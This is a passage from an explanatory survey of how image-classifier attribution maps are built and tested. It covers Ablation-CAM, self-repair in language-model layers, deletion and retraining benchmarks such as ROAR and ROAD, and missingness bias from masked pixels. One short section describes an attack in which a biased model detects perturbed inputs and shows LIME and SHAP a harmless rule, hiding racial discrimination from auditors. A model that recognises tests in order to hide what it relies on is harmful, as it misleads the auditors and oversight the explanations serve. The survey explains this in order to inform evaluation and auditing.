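5. Multiply each channel's map by its weight, add up the results, set negative values to zero, and enlarge the sum to the size of the photograph.

If the score is 8 and removing a channel lowers it to 6, that channel's weight is 0.25. The channel then contributes 1 wherever its value is 4.

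Grad-CAM builds its maps the same way but computes the weights from derivatives, which can miss the effect of removing a whole channel when the classifier is confident. Desai and Ramaswamy report that their maps did better than Grad-CAM's in objective and subjective evaluations.

Ablation-CAM's main advantage over occlusion is that it removes a channel's response from the whole image in a single run. If one channel responds to the snow around a polar bear, Ablation-CAM can therefore mark the entire background. It also avoids having to choose a patch size or add grey squares to the image. A layer with 512 channels takes 512 runs, but each run computes only the later layers.

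The map is correct only if each channel preserves location, so that a value in its top left corner describes the top left corner of the photograph. This holds roughly in convolutional networks, although deep units respond to fairly wide areas, as the measured receptive fields showed. The assumption is much riskier in a vision transformer, because every layer mixes information from all the patches. The method also gives each channel one weight for the entire image, so if a channel responds to two dogs and only one of them affects the score, the map will highlight both.

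Ablation-CAM's weights can distort the map even when the locations are right. In some networks, including ResNet-50, the last step averages each channel over the image, multiplies each average by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose two channels have the same multiplier and averages of 1 and 3. They contribute to the score in the ratio 1 to 3, and their Ablation-CAM weights are in the same ratio. But the method then multiplies those weights by the channels' maps, whose totals are also in the ratio 1 to 3, so the channels contribute to the picture in the ratio 1 to 9. Grad-CAM's weights give the correct ratio here because the score is a weighted sum.

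In the two-region example, suppose one channel responds to the bear (A) and another to the snow (B). In the AND version, removing either channel lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so both get a weight of 0.89 and the map marks both regions. In the OR version, both weights are zero and the map is blank, as with occlusion. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also avoids derivatives, but it tests what each channel's region can do alone, by using the channel's map as a mask on the photograph and deriving the channel's weight from the resulting score. Either mask raises the score by 0.8 in the OR version, but neither raises it in the AND version, so this method has difficulty with AND instead.

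### Backup and self-repair

In the OR case inside a network, either of two units can support the decision alone, so removing one does not change it. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites this kind of redundancy as a reason experiments on single units can mislead. An earlier study found little sign that selective units mattered when it removed them one at a time, but some benefit when it removed several together.

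Training can create this redundancy. *Dropout*, a common technique, switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half the channels in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing a single unit afterwards did much less damage to the class it affected most. The information about each class had spread over many units. According to Li and Janson, dropout makes zero ablation more accurate because later layers learn to treat zero as "no information", but it also makes each unit less important and the network harder to study part by part.

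Some networks have backups without any such training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout, as it completed factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. They used the layer's outputs for 15 other statements as replacements.

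For most layers and statements, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also disrupts the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention step in layer 18, the attention step in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later feed-forward steps, which normally push the preferred answer down, also did so less strongly.

Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit, and when it is removed, the later layers add 2 more than before. The layer's direct effect is 3, but its total effect is only 1. Someone who looked only at the ablation result would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution.

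McGrath and colleagues call this *self-repair* and named it after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when somebody cut one off. They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the repair is only partial on average. They also describe the individual examples as largely anecdotal and aren't certain what layer 20 replaces. It may restore only the missing support for the answer, or it may also restore other features that layer 18 would have supplied to later layers. Removing several layers together could help distinguish these possibilities.

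In ordinary redundancy, both units are active before either is removed, and either is enough, whereas in self-repair the second unit does little until the first is removed. Both cases match the OR version, so the final scores alone can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires recording the second unit's own contribution before and after removing the first, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers.

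*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) address the same subject, and the later title makes a stronger claim about how quickly layers respond. If current models correct changes within a layer or so, removing one layer at a time will understate each layer's contribution in these models too.

### One unit, many units or an average

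Removing one unit at a time finds units that are necessary when all the others are present. It takes 512 runs per image for a layer of 512 units, and it works in the AND version. If removing a unit has no effect, the result is much harder to interpret, because the unit may be irrelevant, it may be redundant, or another unit may compensate for its removal.

Group ablation can reveal redundancy, but only if the right units are removed together, and a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs. A greedy search like the one from 2018 tests fewer combinations, but in the OR version it has no basis for choosing the first unit, because no single removal lowers the score. Ranking units by how much the score drops when each is removed alone has the same weakness, since two fully redundant units would both rank near the bottom.

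The scene classifier provides a partial check on this. Removing all 492 of the lowest-ranked units for a class at once lowered accuracy on that class by only 3.6 points on average. The drop should have been much larger if many of those units had been important but redundant. Unless other effects of the removal made up for the loss, the top 20 units contained most of what the network needed for each class.

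Shapley values credit both units in the OR version but, as with image regions, can't distinguish it from the AND version without an interaction score. They also give a backup unit the same credit as the unit it replaces, even if the backup contributed nothing to the decision on the untouched image. That credit is a reasonable measure of the backup's capability but a wrong account of its role in that decision.

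Li and Janson point out that Shapley values can be combined with any kind of ablation, including their own. The choice of ablation matters more for Shapley values than for removing single units. Halfway through a random order of removal, half the units are missing, and later layers may receive a combination of values very unlike any they received in training. A constant that can harmlessly replace one unit may do harm when 255 others are missing too.

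## Testing the maps by deletion, retraining and planted evidence

The methods described so far often produce different maps of the same photograph, and nobody has the right answer to check them against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that researchers would not need to estimate what matters to a network if they already knew it. A map's plausibility is therefore little proof that it is correct. Schulz and colleagues imagine a map that highlights the rails in a photograph of a locomotive. The map may be wrong, or the network may recognise trains by their tracks.

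### Deletion and insertion curves

The oldest tests cover pixels in the order given by the map and run the classifier again after each step. A *deletion curve* starts with the whole image and removes the most important pixels first, so the class score should fall quickly. An *insertion curve* starts with everything covered and restores the most important pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. The area under the curve summarizes each test and should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Many papers remove the least important pixels first instead of inserting the most important ones. If covered pixels are filled in the same way, this gives the insertion curve in reverse.

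Suppose an image has four equal parts: the bear (A), the snow (B) and two parts that the classifier does not use (C and D). In the OR version, a map that ranks them A, B, C, D gives deletion scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.40. The table compares this map with one that ranks the snow last.

| Ranking | Version | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion |
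|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | OR | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A, C, D, B | OR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| A, B, C, D | AND | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, C, D, B | AND | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Insertion doesn't detect the missing snow in the OR version because the bear alone restores the score, and deletion doesn't detect it in the AND version because removing the bear alone destroys the score. The difference between the two areas reveals the mistake in both versions, but not which version the classifier follows.

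Pihlgren and Främling used this difference, known as *symmetric relevance gain*, to compare over 300 procedures, because the ranking of methods by either curve alone can change with the filling. Schulz and colleagues also argue against relying on deletion alone, because networks can react strongly to small changes. Covering a tile may therefore disrupt the output even if the tile contained no meaningful evidence, and a map can score well on deletion by marking such tiles. In 2022, researchers found that random and real explanations scored alike on a convolutional network, for reasons the next section explains.

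### Random sets instead of one order

A deletion curve tests only one sequence of removals. *Sensitivity-n*, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses many random sets of n pixels. For each set T, the test records two numbers:

- the sum of the map's values over T
- f(x) − f(x without T), the loss in class score when T is removed

It then calculates the correlation between the two across all the sets. A correlation of 1 means the map predicts perfectly which sets cause the larger losses.

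Schulz and colleagues used 1,000 images and 100 random sets for each value of n, which ranged from a single pixel to 80% of the image. When they removed individual pixels, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale. When they removed 8-pixel tiles, scores reached about 30% of the scale and the methods became easier to tell apart. Scattered pixels leave most of an object visible, so removing them changes the classifier's score very little.

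Even a perfect method can get a low correlation if regions interact. In the four-part image, two parts can be removed in six ways. The Shapley values are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for the others. In the OR version, only removing A and B together lowers the score, but the map also predicts a loss for the four pairs that contain just one of them. The correlation is 0.77. It is also 0.77 in the AND version, where five of the six pairs lower the score by the full 0.8. No other map could do better in either version, because the test adds up one number per region, while the effect of removing A depends on whether B is also removed.

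### Finding the object

A third type of test compares the map with the object's location. The pointing game checks only the map's highest point. Schulz and colleagues used a stricter test. If the box around an object contained n pixels, they counted how many of the map's n highest pixels lay inside it. They included only images in which the box covered less than a third of the picture. They decided against adding up the map's values inside the box because a few extreme pixels could dominate the total. On ResNet-50, that sum ranked plain derivative maps first.

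The size of the objects strongly affects the score. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A randomly chosen point fell inside the box around the object in 61% of cases. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, a vision transformer that restricts attention to small windows, but this meant only that the map's peak always fell inside a large box near the centre of the picture. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines instead of boxes, only 51% of the map's total weight lay on the object, compared with 18% for a random map.

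A more precise outline makes this a better test of object location, but a correct map still fails the test if the network relies on something other than the object, as with the spoon and the chocolate sauce. Location tests are informative about reliance only where there is independent evidence that the network uses the object itself.

### Judging one perturbation by another

Deletion and sensitivity-n do measure the classifier's response, but they do so by perturbing the image, so they can favour methods that perturb it in the same way. For example, Schulz and colleagues found that an occlusion map made with 8-pixel tiles performed perfectly on sensitivity-n when the test removed very few tiles of the same size. This was guaranteed because the map already contained the losses that the test was measuring.

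The same occlusion map did badly when Schulz and colleagues removed many tiles one after another. On ResNet-50, the area between its two removal curves was only 0.162, compared with 0.536 for Grad-CAM. Both results are correct, because the map gave the exact loss from removing each tile on its own, and those losses were a poor guide to the effect of removing many tiles together.

Using the same filling for the map and the deletion test causes a similar problem. If the classifier treats a grey square in the sky as evidence for another class, an occlusion map made with grey squares will mark the sky as important, and a deletion test that uses grey will confirm it. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2020), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison*, found that even apparently neutral fillings affected both the maps and their evaluation. They also found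 that perturbation methods were inconsistent with one another, both in producing maps and in evaluating them.

The circularity is stronger when a method is optimised for the kind of test later used to evaluate it. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains a model to rank image regions, therefore adds other tests to its deletion and insertion results, including a comparison with object outlines. The new method also did better on these tests, which makes it less likely that its deletion and insertion results came only from the training objective. However, the comparison with outlines again measures location.

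### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues wanted to separate the loss of information from the effect of giving a network unfamiliar images. Their test, *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"), trains a new network on images with holes:

1. Train a network and make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Repeat this for several fractions, from 10% to 90%.
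3. For each fraction, train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower accuracy means a better map, and removing random pixels provides the comparison.

When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The images therefore still contained enough information for fairly accurate classification, and most of the original fall came from the first network's inability to handle the alteration.

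Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. Plain derivatives, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal in every collection, at every fraction of pixels removed. SmoothGrad didn't beat random removal either, although it averaged 15 maps. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the values in each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, calculates the variance across the maps. Squaring a single map was only slightly better than random, so squaring alone doesn't explain the improvement.

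The study didn't include occlusion, LIME or RISE. ROAR requires a map for every training image, so testing perturbation methods with it takes a great deal of computation. With 8,000 masks per image, RISE would need more than 10 billion runs of the classifier for ImageNet.

On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, Zhang and colleagues applied ROAR to extremal perturbations and to DeepSHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the information bottleneck methods. With DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smooth maps had an advantage, so they smoothed their own InputIBA maps, which then did about as well as extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM.

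### A different network

ROAR never measures how the original network responds to the altered images. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that results from a series of retrained networks reflect the informative features of the dataset more than the network being explained.

Suppose that either the bear or the snow is enough to identify polar bear images perfectly, but the original network uses only the snow. A correct map therefore marks only the snow. When ROAR removes the snow from every image and trains a new network, that network learns to recognise the bear instead, so accuracy stays the same and the correct map gets the worst possible score. A map that wrongly marks both regions scores much better, because removing both leaves the new network with nothing to learn from.

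Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant evidence can hide a good map's effect, so they remove several fractions of the pixels, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once all the evidence is gone. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. The map that marks both regions is a counterexample, because removing the bear hurts the new network even though the original network never used it.

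Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove a related result with two features, only one of which determines the label. If a map depends on the model and sometimes marks the other feature, removing that feature does not lower a retrained model's accuracy. A map that always marks the informative feature, regardless of the model, gets a better score even though it contains no information about the model.

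### Information in the shape of the holes

A retrained network can also learn from the position of the missing pixels. If a map always covers the object, the holes reveal the object's outline. The earlier experiments on tiny pixel subsets had a similar weakness, because the choice of pixels could reveal the original prediction.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the pattern of removed pixels reveals about an image's class. They trained a ResNet-18 on masks from CIFAR-10 images that showed only whether each pixel was kept or removed. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on whole images. Such a map would score poorly under ROAR, because accuracy stays high after removal.

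Their alternative, *ROAD* ("remove and debias"), tries to make the holes hard to find. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise, so that a network can't recognise a filled pixel by its exact relation to its neighbours.

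Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlations between versions.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
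| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the ranking once the removed pixels were less obvious, so ROAD omits it. ROAD therefore tests the original network, which answers the objection that retraining tests a different one. Omitting retraining also cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33. But agreement between the versions with and without retraining doesn't show that either is right, because they may share a bias.

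### Why compact holes score better

Song and colleagues found such a bias in both tests. They removed either random pixels or a single random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species and then retrained the network. Neither choice used any information about the network.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels (%) | Accuracy, random rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
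| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A random rectangle scores far better on ROAR than randomly chosen pixels. A method that beats the random-pixel baseline may therefore be no better than a random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the improvement may have come from the shape of the removed region.

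Song and colleagues also blurred existing maps. This lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. As they point out, blurring can't add information about the network. But the better scores may still be deserved, because averaging can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information, and blurring may do the same for a noisy map. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias, because it contained no information about the network.

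The way ROAD fills in removed pixels helps explain why it has the same bias. If a single pixel is missing, its eight neighbours usually give a good estimate of it, so little information is lost. The middle of a large hole has no known neighbours, so the filling there is mostly a smooth blend of colours from the edge. Removing half the pixels in one block therefore destroys much more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

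### Planting the answer

Researchers can know which feature matters if they build a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label. If they assign two labels to photographs at random and add a small marker to every photograph with the first label, any classifier that reaches 95% accuracy on new photographs must be using the marker. A map that doesn't highlight the marker is wrong. However, the classifier may use only one corner of the marker. If the researchers plant two markers that always appear together, they won't know which one it uses.

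Researchers can also restrict the classifier instead of the data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their ten-word review classifiers. LIME did well on those simple classifiers, but that doesn't show it does equally well on deep networks.

Hooker and colleagues planted evidence to test ROAR itself. They generated examples with 16 features according to

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain the signal z. All 16 contain the shared noise η, which is typically about ten times stronger. The vector d sets how strongly it affects each feature, and ε is a little extra noise.

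Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without the signal first. When they removed features in that order and retrained a linear model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly given a good score to a bad ranking.

The formula allows another explanation. The noise is shared, so a model can estimate it from features without the signal and subtract it. In a simpler case with two features, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the inputs are 6 and 5 and the output is 1. Replacing x₂ with 0 changes the output to 6, so the model relies heavily on x₂ even though x₂ alone carries no information about the label.

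With 0 as the replacement value, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all give x₁ an importance of 6 and x₂ an importance of −5, which correctly describes this model. A benchmark that accepted only x₁ as important would count x₂ as an error.

A linear model trained on the 16 features will generally use the 12 in the same way. After those 12 are removed, a retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the remaining four, so it loses little accuracy. The experiment confirms that ROAR finds where the information about the label is. But the quick fall in accuracy without retraining may have been an accurate sign of what the original model used. To find out what a classifier relies on, researchers need to plant evidence that it cannot do without and make sure that nothing else helps it use that evidence.

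Some benchmarks for image classifiers use synthetic pictures, which let researchers control where the evidence is. According to Nishankar and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI covers only derivative-based and Grad-CAM-type methods on convolutional networks. FunnyBirds adds perturbation methods and a vision transformer. The question about x₂ applies to these benchmarks too, since a trained network may use parts of a picture that the benchmark's designers regarded as background.

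### Vision transformers in 2026

Researchers developed most of these tests on convolutional networks, and the rankings of explanation methods don't carry over well to other networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the pointing game on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them vision transformers or close relatives. The rank correlation between networks averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the 0.61 for a random point. The networks also differ in size, so the type of network may not be the only cause.

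Different tests of the same network also give conflicting results. The benchmark includes a *faithfulness estimate*, which covers 448 pixels at a time and compares the map's values with the changes in output. Higher scores are better on both tests in the table.

| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, ViT-B/16 | Faithfulness estimate, ResNet-50 | Faithfulness estimate, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
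| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.160 | 0.079 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.170 | 0.089 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.015 | −0.051 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.229 | 0.013 |

On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, LIME was the best of the three perturbation methods at finding the object and RISE was the worst, but their positions were reversed on the faithfulness estimate. RISE also had the best average rank for stability when the image changed slightly, but its maps were almost flat and so had little room to change. The differences in the faithfulness estimate narrowly missed statistical significance across the eight networks, so they are only weak evidence that one method describes a network better than another.

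Another test in the benchmark, *faithfulness correlation*, works much like sensitivity-n, with random sets of 224 pixels. The methods' scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.57), and every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085. The settings probably explain much of this. A set of 224 pixels covers 0.4% of the image, and Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets per image. With 20 sets, chance alone makes a correlation vary by about 0.23, which is similar to the spread they measured between images (0.22 to 0.25). They note that other settings might give a different result.

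Before scoring, they replaced every map value with its absolute value, which may also have weakened both faithfulness tests. If covering a region raises the class score, an occlusion map correctly gives that region a negative value. Taking the absolute value makes it positive, which wrongly implies that covering the region lowers the score.

The order in which patches are removed can change which method scores better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of a vision transformer's input one by one and compared its own method, BiCAM, with an earlier one, AGCAM. On ImageNet, BiCAM did better when the least important patches were removed first (an area of 0.548 against 0.530, higher is better). AGCAM did slightly better when the most important were removed first (0.161 against 0.165, lower is better). BiCAM had the larger difference between the two areas, 0.382 against 0.369.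 All of these scores came from setting the removed patches to zero.

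## Images with holes: false results and remedies, 2017 to 2026

Setting a patch to zero leaves a blank square in the photograph, and few training photographs contain blank squares. Any fall in the class score therefore combines the effect of losing evidence with the effect of the square itself. The second effect, called *missingness bias*, can be large because classifiers often give confident answers to meaningless inputs. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, mention a handwritten-digit classifier that classified an image of random noise with 91% confidence.

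### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They cut each photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed them step by step, either in random order or by importance on a map of derivatives, starting with the most or the least important. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 but left them out of the input for ViT-S, something a convolutional network doesn't allow.

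When some patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Across the collection, with half of every image missing, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's were still spread fairly evenly over the 1,000 classes.

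Jain and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to check how close in meaning each changed prediction was to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, while ViT-S tended to switch to a related class.

ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the patches ranked least important were removed first. This alone is weak evidence that the black squares left by removal affect the predictions, because the ranking relied on derivatives, which are a poor guide to which patches a network uses. The wrong labels are stronger evidence. Missing parts might lead the network to label a flatworm as a slug or a leaf, but only the black squares could lead it to label the image as a crossword.

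The bias also appeared in ResNet-18, Inception v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, and with irregular segments instead of squares. It was weaker for very large patches. Replacing black with the average colour, or with a random colour for each image or each pixel, made little difference. Blur reduced the bias, but partly because it removes less of the image. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that they had blurred completely.

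Transformers can also give false results when the holes consist of black pixels. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor", even when only part of the relevant area was visible. When they masked irrelevant areas instead, the answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A doctor who trusted that experiment would conclude that the network had based its diagnosis on healthy tissue.

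Jain and colleagues tried a similar experiment on everyday photographs. They trained networks to list the objects in a picture, then removed the people from 21,634 images and compared the lists from before and after, ignoring the "person" class. ResNet-50's lists changed more than ViT-S's. Some of those changes may have been legitimate, since a network can reasonably use a person as a clue that a tennis racket is nearby, but the experiment can't be used to determine how many.

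### LIME in eight colours

LIME covers many segments at once, so holes should distort its results more than those of most methods. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. They used 1,000 random masks for each map. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the highest-ranked patches from both maps and divided the number of shared patches by the number of distinct patches in the two lists combined.

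Two maps that each pick 20 of 196 patches at random share about two, which gives a similarity of 2/38, or 0.05. ResNet-50's maps agreed little more than random maps did. Some of the disagreement could be sampling noise, because 1,000 masks is a modest number for 196 patches. But a reader who sees only one map cannot tell that another colour would have produced a quite different one.

ViT-S's maps agreed perfectly whatever the filling colour, because the program leaves patches out and the colour never enters the calculation. The method therefore has one fewer arbitrary setting, but the agreement doesn't show that the maps are right.

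The next experiment compared the maps by a deletion test. Jain and colleagues removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how often the decision changed. They tested four maps on each network:

- the LIME map for that network
- the LIME map for a second network of the same design, trained from different random starting weights
- the LIME map for the other kind of network
- a random map

On ResNet-50, all four maps changed the decision about equally often. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed the decision most often, followed by its twin's map, while ResNet-50's map and the random map had little effect.

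The ResNet-50 result is mainly a failure of the test. If black patches change the decision wherever they are, removing important patches can't do much better than removing others. ResNet-50's LIME map might still be partly correct. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the map itself. Other deletion tests did find differences between methods on ResNet-50, perhaps because they recorded the class score at every step instead of only when the decision changed.

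Masks optimised by Fong and Vedaldi's method also did no better than random on ResNet-50. But Jain and colleagues replaced the masked regions with black and used one mask value per patch, whereas the original experiments mostly used blur and a finer mask. The result is a reason to be wary of black fillings, but it doesn't refute the 2017 masks.

### No filling is neutral

People often fill the removed parts of an image with black because black pixels have a value of zero, which adds nothing to a simple weighted sum. Jain and colleagues object that black is still no less arbitrary than other colors if the network also adds constants, or if only part of the image is black.

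Even a linear classifier depends on the filling. If a pixel has value x and weight w, replacing it with r changes the score by

w × (x − r)

A pixel that already matches the filling gets an importance of zero, however large its weight. The fur of a black cat therefore gets no importance when the filling is black, but can get a great deal when it is white. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found a similar problem in integrated gradients, which measures importance relative to a reference image. According to Jain and colleagues, the method's maps are quite sensitive to the colour of that reference.

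In the two-region example, a filling can make one version look like the other. If the classifier needs both the bear and the snow (the AND version) and the investigator paints the snow white, the classifier may treat the white area as snow and keep its score at 0.9, so the snow looks dispensable. In the OR version, suppose any black square lowers the score to 0.2 by making the picture look like a puzzle. Blacking out either region then overturns the decision, so both look necessary when neither is.

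Repeating an experiment with several fillings is an easy precaution. If a result appears only with grey, the grey filling itself probably caused it. Agreement between fillings is not conclusive, however, because they can share a bias. With ResNet-50, for example, the average colour and random colours caused much the same errors as black.

### A classifier that recognises the test

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) turned this weakness into an attack. A model that can distinguish perturbed inputs from real ones can treat them differently. A dishonest lender could use a model that classifies real applicants by race but switches to a harmless rule, such as one based on income, whenever an input looks artificial.

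If LIME tests 1,000 altered records and the program recognises 980 of them as altered, the linear model describes the harmless rule almost entirely and gives race an importance near zero. As Qiu and colleagues summarise the finding, a difference between perturbed and original data can lead LIME and SHAP to give innocent explanations of biased classifiers.

ResNet-50 does the same thing by accident: it behaves differently on masked images, labelling some as crossword puzzles, and LIME tests it mostly on masked images. The attack depends on inputs that look artificial, so an auditor could make it harder by changing only the applicant's race and leaving the rest of a real record intact.

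### Fillings that look natural

An obvious remedy is to replace the region with plausible content. Zintgraf and colleagues refined occlusion this way, averaging the class score over ten fillings that were likely given the neighbouring pixels. This makes the result less dependent on any one filling but takes ten times as much computation.

Later researchers trained a second network to fill in the missing part of the image. Sridhar and colleagues cite two examples, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2019) and *Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Input Features Using Generative Models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020). A good fill-in network leaves no square edges that the classifier could mistake for a crossword.

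The result now depends on what the second network paints. If a bear's legs are visible below the hole, the network may paint another bear, and the score barely changes. If it paints a seal, the score for "polar bear" falls partly because of new evidence for "seal". Qiu and colleagues also object that generating fillings takes a lot of computation, and that an image that looks plausible to a person may still be unlike the training data to the classifier. Sridhar and colleagues add that this approach may require training a separate filling network for each model.

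Whether a likely filling measures the classifier or its data depends on the definition of reliance, which the next section takes up.

### Leaving the patches out

A vision transformer can process an image that has missing patches, so the holes don't need to be filled. It represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Its layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the removed patches after adding the codes. The remaining tokens kept their position codes, which preserved the information about where each patch came from.

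Leaving out the tokens for masked patches helped ViT-S avoid predicting mazes and crosswords, but the choice of network also helped. When Jain and colleagues painted the patches black instead, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Leaving the tokens out reduced the bias further. Switching from black squares on ResNet-50 to missing tokens on ViT-S changes both the network and the masking method, so only part of the improvement comes from the missing tokens.

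The procedure requires no training, but it restricts the shape and strength of the holes. If a segment covers only a corner of a patch, the program has to drop the entire patch, removing slightly more of the image than intended. A patch also can't be partly removed, which rules out the usual way of optimising a mask, because that needs values between 0 and 1.

Missing tokens are not completely neutral. A network that has always received 196 tokens may behave differently with 60, and the position codes still reveal where the gaps are. XGBoost, a different kind of model that combines many decision trees, has built-in support for missing values, but Sridhar and colleagues found that using it increased the bias on two medical datasets, one on breast cancer and one on fetal heart rates.

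*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) changes the network so that masked areas have less influence. Sridhar and colleagues cite this work but consider such changes hard to make and specific to one network design.

### Training with holes

Training a classifier on images with holes makes it less sensitive to the holes themselves. Jain and colleagues trained new networks with a random half of the patches missing from each training image. ResNet-50 then kept its decisions for much longer as patches were removed. The deletion test also began to work, since removing patches according to the network's own LIME map changed more decisions than following a random map or the maps for other networks. ViT-S behaved much as it had before, so Jain and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary for transformers that leave out the tokens for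 missing patches.

Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The more serious drawback, as with ROAR, is that the new network is a different classifier and may use evidence that the old one did not use.

This objection does not apply if the network trained on images with holes is the one people will use. Someone who plans to explain a classifier by masking can include masked images in its training. The method is of little help to an auditor who receives a finished classifier, and of no help if the auditor can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

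### Weighting images by how normal they look

Qiu and colleagues gave less weight to perturbed images that looked abnormal, without changing the classifier or how the holes were filled. Their method multiplies each class score by s, an estimate of how well the perturbed image fits the training data. They considered discarding abnormal images instead, but a fixed cut-off is hard to set and treats all the remaining images alike.

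The estimate comes from a second network trained on the same data. This network compares the features of an image with a typical direction for each class and records the highest similarity, h. The estimate is then

s = (h for the perturbed image − h for a fully grey image) / (h for the original image − h for a fully grey image)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If h is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for the grey image and 0.5 for the perturbed one, s is 0.5. A class score of 0.9 then counts as 0.45.

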